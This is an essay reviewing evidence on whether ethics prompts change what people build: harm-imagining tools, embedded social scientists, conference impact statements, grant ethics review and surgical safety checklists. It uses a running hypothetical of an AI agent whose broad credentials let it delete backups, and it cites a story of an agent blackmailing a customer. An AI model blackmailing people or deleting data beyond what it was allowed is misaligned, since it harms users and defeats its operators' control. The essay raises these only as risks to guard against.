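Values levers, the practices that prompt developers to discuss values, may be harder to find in software that users never see. In *That's Not An Architecture Problem!*, Shilton (2015) compared two contrasting projects and found that the practicalities of what developers were designing affected their willingness to consider future ethical problems. One difficulty was deciding which layer of a technology an ethical issue belongs to. An infrastructure engineer could similarly say that customers' privacy isn't a permissions problem, even though permissions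 determine which messages an AI agent can read.

### Tools for imagining harms

Researchers have also built tools that suggest possible harms while a developer is working. An early one is *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024), an add-on designed at Google for the software in which people write instructions for language models. When someone writes instructions for a therapy chatbot, for example, Farsight displays a warning symbol and news reports about related AI incidents. It also lists possible uses, affected people and harms, which a language model generates and the developer can edit.

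The researchers first interviewed 10 Google employees who had experience writing such instructions. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harms while writing them, but none of the other six did.

Wang and colleagues then tested Farsight with 42 people who build AI prototypes. After using it, participants were better at identifying an application's potential harms on their own, and they rated it more useful and usable than existing resources. They also paid more attention to users and less to the model. Asking people to find harms unaided is a better test than asking whether they liked the tool, but it measures only whether they notice harms, and Farsight didn't help anyone reduce the harms they found.

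Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues looked at whether designers changed their designs. Their toolkit combines a library of things AI can do, 24 cards about values and the harms that threaten them, and a blank grid for setting one value against another. In a survey, 30 designers watched videos of an early version and rated its usefulness at 6.47 out of 7, but their likelihood of adopting it at 5.57. Most were reluctant to leave the software they normally worked in, so the researchers rebuilt the toolkit inside FigJam, an online whiteboard that many designers already use.

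Twelve professional designers then spent about 45 minutes using the new version to design an AI product for students or city residents. One sketched a feature that would suggest a break whenever the AI detected stress. After placing the autonomy card next to the creativity support card, this designer realized the feature took a choice away from the student and restructured the whole concept. Another, who had planned a personalized neighborhood feed for each resident, added a shared feed that everyone would see.

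These are changes to designs, which Farsight didn't measure. However, there was no comparison group, and designers revise their sketches anyway. The assignment also required the designers to center values such as autonomy and well-being, so the cards weren't the only prompt. No independent evaluator judged whether the revised concepts were better.

The researchers compared designers who found harm cards in the first ten minutes with those who found them later. The early group averaged 3.26 major revisions and the late group 1.84. If this difference held up, it would be a reason to raise harms before people settle on an idea. But the designers had all the cards from the start, so those who looked at harms early may already have been more inclined to rethink their work. Whole-number counts from 12 designers split into two groups also can't average 3.26 or 1.84, so either the researchers counted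 some revisions as fractions or the figures contain an error.

Engineers may react differently from designers. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues designed the toolkit to slow people down, and they warn that people whose jobs reward speed and technical precision may find this a burden.

In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) tried matching a new product with cases from a collection of 2,034 past incidents. For a digital wallet, their system retrieved a case in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations. A developer might miss this kind of connection because the two products have little in common except that both hold information people want to keep private.

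Tang and colleagues asked 21 people with AI experience, including graduate students and researchers, to diagram their plan for assessing a product's risks. The participants then used RiskLens and could revise their diagrams. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 qualities in the survey, including rigor and completeness. But the only comparison was with their own earlier plans, and people who have just spent time improving a plan will probably think it has improved. The participants also became more confident in their plans, but that may not mean the plans were better. Some of Jørgensen's software developers also became more confident after listing more risks, while their estimates became less realistic.

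### Choosing what to build

Developers usually open these tools after someone has decided what to build. *Making the Right Thing* (Jung, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) moved the questions to that earlier decision. The researchers gave 15 AI professionals, in four teams, six ideas for AI products in education. The participants answered 15 questions about each idea they rated, under the headings "Would people want it?", "Can we build it?" and "Can we afford it?" The researchers mixed commercial questions with ethical ones, such as how likely the product was to harm users and how easily bad actors could misuse it. Each team then discussed its answers and placed the ideas on a chart of risk against benefit.

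The teams were good at picking out the ideas with low risks and high benefits, and they were open to considering ethics at this stage. It helped that the researchers had chosen ideas with a wide range of risks, some inspired by real incidents. The experiment shows that professionals will make such choices when asked, though nobody had to give up an idea of their own. It doesn't show that the questions improved those choices, because no team sorted the ideas without the questions.

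*AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) offers a more pointed question for this stage: can the AI realistically perform as well as the task requires? Moderate accuracy is enough for a voicemail transcript but not for a court transcript. Likewise, an agent that gets 99% of its changes right might be fine for editing a help page but not for altering a production database. Saxena and colleagues drew on 774 cases to make seven charts for answering this question. They applied the charts to six case studies themselves, so there is no evidence yet of how the charts affect a product team's choices.

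### Stories for people who think ethics doesn't apply to them

Tools like these do little to help developers who see no reason to use them. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe this problem at a technology organization. Its governance team had put a lot of work into templates and training for responsible AI (RAI), but data scientists mostly ignored them. When the researchers asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately answered that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project."

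The researchers thought that people had grown used to news stories about problems such as biased hiring tools and dismissed them as irrelevant. So they built a system that takes a description of someone's own project and generates "sticky stories" about harms it could cause. The stories are meant to be concrete, severe, surprising, varied and relevant. In one, a company uses AI to schedule elevator repairs. The AI gives low priority to a rarely used elevator, but it is the accessible one that a disabled employee depends on. The elevator eventually breaks down and traps him for hours.

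Nahar and colleagues tested the stories on 29 people who work with machine learning. Participants first looked for possible harms in their own projects without stories. The researchers then randomly assigned them either sticky stories or ordinary AI-generated stories of about the same length, and participants repeated the exercise for a different fairness goal.

| Stories in the second task | Minutes on first task | Minutes on second task | New categories of harm found |
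|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.5 | 8.3 | 0.31 |
| Sticky | 5.4 | 16.6 | 1.38 |

This study gives stronger evidence than the studies of RiskLens and the toolkit because it had random assignment and a comparison group, and people worked on their own projects. The sticky stories clearly held people's attention, but it is less clear how much they improved anyone's ability to find harms, since a participant could read about an unfamiliar kind of harm in a story and then add it to the list. Participants only listed harms and ways to reduce them, and the researchers didn't examine any changes to the participants' systems.

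One participant who worked on code generation began by saying that the field's harms to society were very low. After reading a sticky story, the participant called it "hypothetically possible, but very implausible", but then acknowledged that a model could favor code written by English speakers. Although the story was far-fetched, it led someone hostile to the subject to a real problem.

However, the system picks the most severe stories it has generated, and some are so dramatic that they are hard to believe. A vivid story about an agent blackmailing a customer could distract the deployment team from the much more likely problem of an agent deleting the backups. Nahar and colleagues measured how long people thought and how many kinds of harm they listed, but neither measure would show whether the stories had made people worry about the wrong things.

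Two months later the researchers sent follow-up questions to 25 of the participants, and nine replied. The six who had seen sticky stories described changes such as recruiting more varied people for data collection or checking data for safety before training a model on it. None of the three who had seen ordinary stories described a concrete change to their work. These are the only reports of later design decisions from any of the harm-imagining studies, but people who had changed nothing were probably less likely to reply, and nobody checked the answers.

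The study also shows why it matters who volunteers. Nahar and colleagues wanted people without a special interest in ethics, so they advertised a study about evaluating machine learning and screened out ethics enthusiasts, but five of the 29 participants turned out to be enthusiasts anyway. The type of story made no substantial difference to the harms those five found, because they were already taking the task seriously. A study that recruits people who like discussing ethics could therefore miss the benefit of a good prompt. It could also make a dull prompt look effective, because enthusiasts will put in effort whatever the prompt.

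### Four questions, asked repeatedly

Unlike a card or a story, a person can adapt questions to the decision at hand. In Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR), a social scientist or humanities scholar joins a lab and repeatedly talks with its members about decisions they are making. Each conversation covers the opportunity (what there is to decide), the relevant considerations, the alternatives and the possible outcomes.

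The visitor would start by asking the deployment team's lead what they have to decide this week. The lead might say they are deciding whether to drop human approval, and that the considerations are speed and the director's deadline. When asked about alternatives, the lead might suggest keeping approval only for destructive commands. They would then talk through the outcomes, comparing a slightly slower release with a possible deletion. The visitor doesn't have to mention ethics or recommend anything. Because the visitor will be back, the lead has a reason to think about alternatives before the next conversation.

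STIR researchers call the resulting changes "modulations". *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that documented modulations in a variety of labs, both in what scientists considered and in what they did. One of these studies found such changes even when the STIR researchers had much less time than usual. These changes took place in working labs, so they are closer to what an AI lab wants than a list of imagined harms. But starting to think about toxic waste counts as a modulation just as switching to a safer chemical does, and only the switch makes a chemist's work safer.

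Lange and colleagues worked in the setting closest to a frontier AI lab. Between 2019 and 2025, they ran more than 70 workshops with engineering teams at Google, using imagined scenarios and structured discussion to help teams see the limits of their perspective. Drawing on this experience, they list 24 ways a workshop can fail. For example, engineers may dismiss a facilitator who doesn't understand the technology, or junior people may keep quiet while senior ones agree with each other.

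That list should be useful to anyone planning such a workshop, but it doesn't show whether the workshops changed any products. Teams at one of the world's largest AI companies took part voluntarily in more than 70 workshops, and Lange and colleagues had no formal measures of outcomes. They describe the list as hypotheses that still need testing.

Lange and colleagues also cite interviews in which engineers, when asked about ethics, often passed responsibility to managers or the legal system. The conversations went better when the interviewer could connect an ethical question to a specific feature of the engineer's work. Someone interviewing the deployment lead should therefore know what the credentials allow. The interviewer can then ask why the agent needs to read the messages table, which is a question for the engineer, rather than whether the lead is comfortable with the privacy implications,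 which is easy to hand over to the lawyers.

### Forty-five minutes with a chatbot

A chatbot could cheaply hold such conversations with every engineer at a lab. Olson and colleagues tested PerspectiveCoach, their chatbot for restating user complaints, on 18 front-end developers, who work on the parts of software that users see. Each developer had five rounds with the chatbot about one complaint, a post about the online harassment of Muslim women during Eid. The whole study took about 45 minutes. Afterward, the developers' average ratings of the tool ranged from 4.58 to 4.74 out of 5 on questions such as whether it was relevant to their work and whether they would use it again.

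Nobody in the study designed anything, so it can't show an effect on designs. The ratings may also be too favorable, because the recruitment platform ties payment to approval of a participant's work, which Olson and colleagues acknowledge may have encouraged answers meant to please.

Besides opinions, they measured only how closely each restatement matched the original post. On the measure that compares meaning instead of wording, about 68% of developers beat their first attempt at least once. This is weak evidence of learning, because if someone's five attempts varied purely at random, the best would beat the first 80% of the time. Only 47% did better on their last attempt than on their first. However, the later rounds often moved on from the post to the developer's own role, which would have made those answers a poorer match, so the developers may have learned something that this measure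 couldn't detect.

For comparison, four pairs of people from a research group restated each other's bad experiences with software. Their first attempts were closer to the original than those of the developers using the chatbot. But each person was talking to a colleague about that colleague's own experience, so this doesn't show that human interviewers are better in general.

PerspectiveCoach also differs from STIR in that developers discuss somebody else's complaint, with no decision pending. A STIR researcher asks about a decision the engineer is facing, so a good answer can change it. Olson and colleagues suggest that a future version of PerspectiveCoach should prompt developers to record concrete design changes and return to them in later sessions. That would bring the chatbot closer to STIR and give researchers a record to check.

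### When the observer is part of the treatment

Shilton and the STIR researchers worked inside the labs they studied, which let them see decisions that surveys would have missed. But the person encouraging engineers to think about values was also the person recording whether they did. An engineer may bring up privacy mainly because a visitor who cares about it is sitting at the next desk. The visitor may then remember that remark better than the decisions in which nobody mentioned privacy.

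The shorter studies have a similar problem. One of the toolkit's creators both interviewed the 12 designers and analyzed the interviews. The designers also had to explain their thinking throughout, as if to a new colleague. Nahar and colleagues had participants think aloud, and they warn that this can change how people solve a problem and make them seem more engaged than they would be in everyday work. Explaining each step to a listener is itself a form of interview-style reflection, so these studies tested the combined effect of a tool and a listener. A busy engineer using the tool alone might get much less from it.

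Larger samples wouldn't remove this problem, but software teams have an advantage over chemistry labs because they usually keep dated copies of every version of their code and configuration files. A lab could randomly choose which teams receive a STIR-style visitor, then ask someone who doesn't know which teams were chosen to compare each team's permission files from before and after the visits. Other teams could get a visitor who asks only about the schedule. If their permissions also became narrower, the change would be due more to having somebody to answer to than to the four questions.

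## What happens when ethical reflection is a required step before approval?

The Google teams who attended ethics workshops chose to take part, as did nearly everyone in the studies of cards, stories and chatbots. An ethics checkpoint also reaches people who would have declined, like the data scientist who immediately answered that a project had no responsible AI concerns. They have to answer to get something they want, such as a publication, a grant or a release.

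When approval depends on written reflection, people have a reason to write whatever will pass. Suppose a deployment team can't release an AI agent until the team lead describes its risks on a form. The lead could spend an afternoon finding out what the agent's credentials allow it to do, and might discover a problem that delays the release. Or the lead could take a minute to write "The agent may make mistakes. We will monitor it closely." If the form would be approved either way, a lead with a deadline will probably write the quick answer.

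### Seven sentences per paper

In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, began requiring every paper to include a broader impact statement on its possible good and bad consequences for society. Authors who thought this didn't apply to their work could say so. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analyzed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers.

The average statement was 169 words long, or about seven sentences. The shortest were only "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on its GPT-3 model, had 4,337 words. The requirement got most authors to write something, though about 10% of papers effectively opted out. In the theory category, 75% of papers discussed impacts, even though NeurIPS had said that very theoretical papers needn't discuss them.

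The amount of thought that went into the statements is harder to measure. Ashurst and colleagues found an average of 4.6 synonyms for "positive" and 3.6 for "negative" per statement. Synonyms for "strength" outnumbered those for "limitation" by about two to one. The researchers call these counts a crude proxy, since an author can describe a benefit to hospitals without using any of those words. They also cite a survey in which the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one.

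Seven sentences may be enough for a paper about a theorem. But Ashurst and colleagues point out that NeurIPS set no quality standard for the statements and gave authors little incentive to engage deeply. Some authors may also have carried over habits from grant applications. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) notes that funders tend to ask about public benefit, which gives applicants little reason to mention harms.

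Authors had already chosen their data and run their experiments by the time they wrote a statement, so writing it could change how they described the work much more easily than it could change the work itself.

### From a statement to a checklist

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after one year. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), that year's program chairs, explain that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. They replaced the statement with a checklist that included a question about whether authors had discussed potential negative impacts on society. Authors could answer "yes", "no" or "n/a".

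The chairs expected some "no" answers and said these were not grounds for rejection. They also told reviewers to reward authors for being open about possible harms. This gave authors less reason to hide a risk, but those who had never thought about risks could also answer "no" with little penalty.

After the statement became optional, far fewer authors discussed the impact of their work. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 32.9% of them. The search could have missed some discussions, but the researchers read a dozen of the papers without a match and found none.

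Liu and colleagues then read a random sample of 231 of these discussions. Only 26 (11%) proposed a way to reduce a harm, and only 5 (2.2%) described something the authors had done to reduce one. One of those five presented a more efficient algorithm as a way to reduce the environmental harm from training large models, though efficiency may have been the aim of the research anyway.

NeurIPS still requires the checklist and rejects papers without review if they omit it. However, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers that answering "no" to some of the questions is typically not grounds for rejection. The conference is therefore stricter about whether authors answer than about what they answer. Authors who answer "no" or "NA" to the question about impacts should nonetheless explain why, according to the guidelines reproduced in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*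 (2024).

ICML, another major machine learning conference, still requires an impact statement but supplies one that authors can copy word for word. It says that the work may have many consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here." ICML intends this statement for papers whose implications are already well known, and warns that its use will be apparent if the paper is later flagged for ethics review. The statement saves authors with routine papers from inventing far-fetched harms, but readers can't tell how much, if at all, an author who used it thought about the paper's consequences.

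### What authors changed after an objection

Reviewers can also raise ethical objections themselves, which are harder for an author to ignore. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) examined how authors responded to such objections at ICLR, a machine learning conference that publishes rejected papers along with their reviews. They found 446 papers that reviewers had flagged for ethics and that later appeared elsewhere after being rejected or withdrawn. For each paper, they compared the old and new versions of the part that had raised concern.

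Of the papers, 217 showed no relevant change. Another 153 had mainly changed in wording, for example by adding a discussion of harms. Only 76 (17%) showed a change in methods or procedures, such as removing details that identified people, obtaining consent or adding a safety evaluation.

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after the paper was rejected. The team invited 25 researchers to an interview, but only three accepted. One said that peer reviews are "mostly to filter out papers", which may give authors a reason to satisfy the reviewer without reconsidering the work.

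The remaining 83% weren't all failures. Some authors already had suitable safeguards when a reviewer flagged their paper, and others may have done everything the reviewer wanted by adding a paragraph. When Liu and colleagues read 96 ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021, they found that 51% recommended identifying or discussing an issue, while only 27% recommended doing something to reduce harm. Nishi and colleagues would also have missed projects that authors abandoned because of an objection. But they had no comparison group of unflagged papers, so some of the 76 changes might have happened anyway.

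The deployment lead could make the same kind of concession. The lead could promise a reviewer on Wednesday to move the backups out of the agent's reach "next week", get approval, and never do it. Nishi and colleagues recommend requiring authors to disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper, so that someone can check what was done about them. A lab could similarly keep the reviewer's objection on file until someone confirms the change, or issue credentials that expire in a week.

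### No answers, no grant

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) requires researchers to answer ethical questions before they begin their research. In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe its first year, when it reviewed grant proposals to an AI institute at the university. Applicants had to describe the risks their project posed to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world. They also had to state principles for reducing those risks and explain how they would apply them in their design.

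Bernstein and colleagues added the second requirement because researchers had been naming risks and then arguing that they were unlikely, as one would expect from people writing to get approval. The requirement makes applicants name a design decision, so reassurance alone is not enough.

The institute first chose the proposals it wanted to fund. At least two faculty members, usually from different fields, then read each one and sent the researchers comments. If the panel had concerns, the researchers had to reply, and the exchange continued until the panel was satisfied or, as a last resort, recommended against funding. The institute kept the final decision but released no money until the process was complete.

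The panel reviewed 41 proposals. It sent back all six large proposals and 10 of the 35 smaller "seed" proposals (29%), and eventually supported every project. On 26 of the 35 seed projects, panelists raised a risk that the researchers hadn't mentioned, so the process did more than have researchers write down what they already knew.

In a survey of the seed-grant researchers, 58% of respondents said the process had influenced the design of their project, as did 67% of those whose proposals had been sent back. But interviews with 16 researchers suggest that the influence was often modest. Four could name a concrete change, including one who was considering reorganizing the whole project around privacy. Six were too early in their projects to name one but expected the process to shape their work. Five said it had changed nothing, and one couldn't act on the panel's concern because the data had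 already been collected.

In a project on detecting stress at work, for example, the researchers recognized that oppressive employers might use the technology to monitor staff, but at first said only that they would take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific design features. The researchers explained how they would protect their data, but not what should happen once companies started selling the technology. After further discussion, they promised to explain their privacy protections, and why these mattered, in every paper from the project. The panel accepted this promise, which was more specific than the original but covered only what the researchers would write and did not bind employers.

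The study had no comparison group, and Bernstein and colleagues had designed the process they were evaluating, although outsiders conducted the interviews. A few participants had applied for the grant partly because of the ethics review, so they may have been unusually receptive. All the survey respondents were willing to go through the process again, but among those whose proposals hadn't come back for discussion, 37% said they would do so only if required, so they would probably skip a voluntary version.

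### Timing, a reader and something to lose

Stanford's process differed from the NeurIPS statement in at least three ways. It came before the work, when researchers could still change the design. Panelists replied to what the researchers had written. And the institute withheld money until the researchers had dealt with the panel's concerns, whereas NeurIPS only required researchers to submit a statement, whatever its quality.

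Knowing that someone will read their answers can change what people write, even before they get any feedback. One engineering researcher told the interviewers that the team had set aside two hours to think of bad uses for its technology because the panel would read its answers: "We don't want to be embarrassed by not having thought about obvious downstream harms."

Because these features all came together at Stanford, the comparison with NeurIPS can't show which mattered most. ICLR reviewers also reply to authors and can help reject their papers, but they do so after the experiments are finished, and most authors didn't change their research. This suggests that feedback and the risk of rejection aren't enough if the questions come late. The two studies aren't directly comparable, though, because Nishi and colleagues compared versions of papers, while Bernstein and colleagues relied on what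 researchers told them. Comparing Stanford's original proposals with the finished projects might also reveal few changes.

Stanford HAI's *Response to NSF’s Request for Information on Research Ethics* (2024) reported that the Stanford process had been required for the institute's research grants for five years. The European Union used a similar sequence for its Horizon 2020 grants, in which applicants completed an ethics checklist before outside experts screened proposals in line for funding. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* explains that applicants had to write an ethics annex only if they declared an issue. This gave them a reason to declare none, which is one argument for having someone else check.

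Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could attach such a review to the approval of new staff. The deployment team needs the review attached to something more immediate, so the infrastructure team could withhold credentials until the lead has explained what the agent needs to do and someone has read the proposed permission file. The lead couldn't release the agent without the credentials, and the review would happen before anybody had built a service that relied on broad access.

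### The fear of box-ticking

A checkpoint can also help people who already want to raise a concern. For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) interviewed and held workshops with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to design an AI fairness checklist. They found that fairness work depended mostly on committed individuals, who risked being seen as obstacles. One participant complained that there was "no checkpoint where someone's supposed to say something", so anyone with a concern had to be an "annoying squeaky wheel".

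When ethical reflection is required, raising a concern becomes part of the job. An engineer on the deployment team who is worried about the backups would no longer have to interrupt a meeting about Thursday's release, because the agenda would include time to discuss them. Another participant said that when time is short, "the first things to go are the ones that aren't official processes."

The same practitioners worried that a checklist would make fairness look like something a team could guarantee by following a procedure. One recalled people completing security checklists and wrongly assuming their products were secure. Another warned that any item with a numerical target would be "easy to game". Others pointed to managers whose companies rewarded them for appearing to have done the right thing.

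Madaio and colleagues responded by writing items to start a discussion and leaving out numerical thresholds. One item is to "scrutinize" plans for possible harms to different groups. They also arranged the checklist by stage of development, from first idea to maintenance after release, and identified moments when teams were already pausing.

Open wording makes an item harder to game with numbers, but a team can still spend two minutes on it and tick the box. Hospitals have a similar problem when staff skip parts of a surgical checklist and record it as complete. A closed question about the backups also encourages a quick answer, but someone can check a random sample of answers against the permission files.

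The study by Madaio and colleagues is good evidence of what practitioners want from a checkpoint and how they expect colleagues to get around it, but they didn't test whether their checklist made any AI system fairer.

### Reviews inside AI companies

Companies have built similar steps into their processes. The 2022 version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard requires teams to complete an impact assessment early in development, get it approved before building starts, and update it before each new stage of release. As written, these rules call for an early assessment and someone to read it, both of which the NeurIPS statement lacked.

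OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic focus their published rules on severe risks from their most capable models. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence on a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards, then makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in 2025, if a model reaches certain capability levels, a governance body must approve the safety argument for it before general release. Anthropic's internal feedback on its risk reports has a similar role. An everyday choice about a coding agent's credentials might never go through any of these reviews.

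Microsoft has published some examples of reviews that changed its decisions. In 2022 it said a review of its synthetic voice tool had led it to restrict which customers could use the tool and to add technical safeguards, because people could use it to impersonate others. The restrictions applied to a real product, but Microsoft chose the example and might have restricted such an obviously risky tool without a formal review.

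None of the four companies appears to have published how often its reviews change a design, or to have compared reviewed projects with similar unreviewed ones. They could produce much of this evidence from records they probably already have. A company could compare the design each team first submitted for review with what the team released, and count the changes that addressed a reviewer's concern. Nishi and colleagues did much the same with papers, using only public records.

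## What do time-outs and checklists in medicine show?

Researchers have counted deaths and complications in hospitals before and after surgical teams began pausing to answer set questions aloud. AI companies haven't published comparable evidence. Most safety prompts are hard to test because the outcomes they are meant to prevent are rare, but surgery goes wrong often enough for a study of a few thousand patients to detect a large improvement.

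### Three pauses in one operation

The best-known medical checklist is the World Health Organization (WHO)'s 19-item Surgical Safety Checklist. WHO (2009) explains in its manual that one person, often a nurse, leads the checks and should stop the team from moving on until they have dealt with each item.

The first pause, called the sign-in, comes before the anesthetic. The leader confirms the patient's identity and consent, the operation and the part of the body, and looks for the surgeon's mark on the skin. The leader then asks the anesthetist whether the patient has an allergy, may have trouble breathing under anesthesia or could lose more than half a liter of blood.

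The time-out comes just before the first cut. Everyone gives their name and role, and the leader asks something like "Does everyone agree that this is patient X, undergoing a right inguinal hernia repair?" The surgeon describes any unusual steps and the likely blood loss. The anesthetist and nurses raise their concerns. Someone confirms that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour and that the correct scans are on display.

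At the sign-out, before the patient leaves the room, a nurse names the operation the team performed, confirms that no sponge, needle or instrument is missing, and reads out the labels on any specimens. The team then discusses the patient's recovery.

WHO recommends spending no more than a minute on each pause and tying every item to a "specific, unambiguous action". For instance, if nobody has given the antibiotics, someone gives them then. An infrastructure engineer could similarly read out an AI agent's permissions before switching on its access, and remove the delete permission on the spot. Some of the checklist's questions are more open, such as whether the anesthetist has any concerns about this patient. "I have no special concern" is an acceptable answer, but an anesthetist can give it without having thought about the patient.

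### From eight hospitals to 101

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries. They followed 3,733 patients before introducing it and 3,955 afterward. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with a major complication fell from 11% to 7%. In the four hospitals in high-income countries, complications clearly fell, but the drop in deaths from 0.9% to 0.6% could have been due to chance.

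The checklist changed what some teams did. At one hospital, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. You would expect this if the checklist worked by getting people to give the drug.

At another hospital, teams were already carrying out all six safety steps that the researchers tracked in 94% of cases, and the checklist didn't change that figure. Complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, which is harder to explain. The introductions and briefings may have helped a lot, but the researchers couldn't measure how consistently teams held them. Something other than the checklist may also have improved. The study by Haynes and colleagues had no comparison hospitals, and people sometimes work more carefully when they know they are being studied.

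In July 2010, without waiting for a second large study, Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used the checklist. This let David Urbach and colleagues test it across a whole province. In *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), they compared the three months before 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with the three months after, covering more than 100,000 operations in each period. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

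The odds ratio for death was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). Because few patients died, this means the risk of death was about 9% lower with the checklist, and the data are reasonably compatible with anything from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. The deaths that Haynes and colleagues reported give an odds ratio of about 0.53, so the interval rules out an improvement of that size in Ontario, unless something else was making surgery more dangerous at the same time.

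The checklist may still have saved lives. Applied to the 106,370 operations in the second period, the confidence interval runs from about 150 deaths prevented to about 20 deaths added over three months. Preventing 150 deaths would easily justify three minutes per operation. So even a huge study can find "no significant effect" without ruling out a benefit that most people would want.

*Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) also reports that none of the 101 hospitals had a significant fall in deaths. This is weak evidence that the checklist doesn't work, because the average hospital had about eight deaths in three months, and even a halving of that number at a single hospital could easily happen by chance.

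### Why did Ontario find so little?

Lucian Leape, a surgeon who studies medical errors, thought many Ontario teams hadn't really used the checklist. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes his editorial, in which he argues that "gaming is universal" and that whoever is responsible for the paperwork will make sure every box is ticked. Leape also noted that 90% of the hospitals that supplied a copy of their checklist had adopted a standard version unchanged. He took this as a sign that staff had never worked together to adapt it.

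Leape's explanation could excuse almost any disappointing result, though he may well have been right about the ticking. Lifebox's *Checking In On The Checklist* likewise says that ample evidence shows the checklist works, and that its impact depends on how well hospitals implement and reinforce it. To test this claim, researchers have to measure how well a hospital uses the checklist before they know its death rate. Otherwise, people can blame the staff for every failure while still counting every success as evidence for the checklist.

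Leape also thought three months was too short for an improvement to appear. Patient Safety Solutions' *Checklists Don’t Always Lead to Improvement* (2014) points out that a Dutch study of a longer checklist, SURPASS, used the same three-month window. Complications fell from 27.3 to 16.7 per 100 patients in that study, but didn't change at comparable hospitals without the checklist. Haynes and colleagues also began collecting data in the first week of use, and most of their hospitals finished within three months. The short window therefore can't explain why Haynes's team found a large benefit and the Ontario researchers didn't.

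Urbach and colleagues suspect that the early results were inflated. The items on the checklist should not be enough, even together, to halve deaths, and earlier research suggested that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of surgical deaths. Patient Safety Solutions adds that large effects in small studies usually shrink in larger replications.

Ontario also had less room to improve. Its death rate before the checklist was already lower than the rate Haynes and colleagues reported after it, though the two studies covered different mixes of operations. Several checklist items, such as marking the surgical site, had long been required there.

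These explanations are compatible. The checklist probably helps less in a hospital that already does most of what is on it, and even less if staff recite it without paying attention. Similarly, if an AI lab's standard credentials already prevent deletion, a question about deletion should add little, even if engineers take it seriously.

### A trial with random timing

*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, by Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, addressed the lack of a comparison group with a stepped-wedge trial. In this design, every group starts without the checklist, and the groups adopt it in an order drawn by lot. During the rollout, some groups have switched and others haven't, which helps separate the checklist's effect from a general improvement over time. In this trial, the groups were five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals, which switched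 three to four weeks apart.

Complications fell from 19.9% to 12.4%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that drop could have been due to chance. The trial's best-known complication rate, 11.5%, covers only operations in which teams completed all three parts of the checklist.

Together, the two figures imply that complications followed about 15% of the 820 operations in which teams skipped some or all of the checklist. Those patients also had fewer complications than patients treated before the checklist was introduced. Using part of it may have helped, but something else may have changed too. Orthopedic operations, which cause fewer complications than most, made up 33% of operations before the checklist and 55% of those with a completed checklist. The checklist's benefit remained when the researchers adjusted for specialty, urgency and the patient's health, but they had randomized only five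 specialties.

This is better evidence than any simple before-and-after comparison, and it suggests that the checklist can prevent complications even in a wealthy health system. Teams may have had fewer complications because they did more of what was on the list. Patient Safety Solutions suspects that the change in a hospital's culture matters more than the checklist itself, but Haugen and colleagues looked for an improvement in safety culture in a related study and didn't find one.

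### Ticking the box and doing the check

In the first half of 2013, nearly all of Ontario's 97 large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. In the Norwegian trial, teams completed it in 73%. Haynes and colleagues found that even with the checklist, only 57% of patients received all six of the safety steps they tracked. Both studies found large benefits with much lower compliance than Ontario's hospitals reported, so Ontario's figures probably reflect how the hospitals counted compliance more than what their surgeons did.

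The difference is fidelity, meaning how fully people carry out a prompt as intended. The only sure way to measure it is to watch them. In 2012, Levy and colleagues watched 142 children's operations at a hospital that had recorded 100% compliance with the part of the checklist that comes before the first cut. Teams carried out an average of four of the 13 items in that part, and no team completed them all. Almost every team did confirm the patient's name and the operation, which is the part that everyone thinks of as the time-out.

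Some studies have compared patients according to how fully their teams completed the checklist. The SURPASS researchers found fewer complications among patients whose teams had completed at least 80% of the items, and a Dutch study of the WHO checklist by van Klei and colleagues also found better results with full completion. Urbach and colleagues point out that teams are most likely to skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die anyway, so this kind of comparison makes the checklist look better than it is. Haynes and colleagues avoided this particular problem by including every eligible patient, regardless of how the team had used the checklist.

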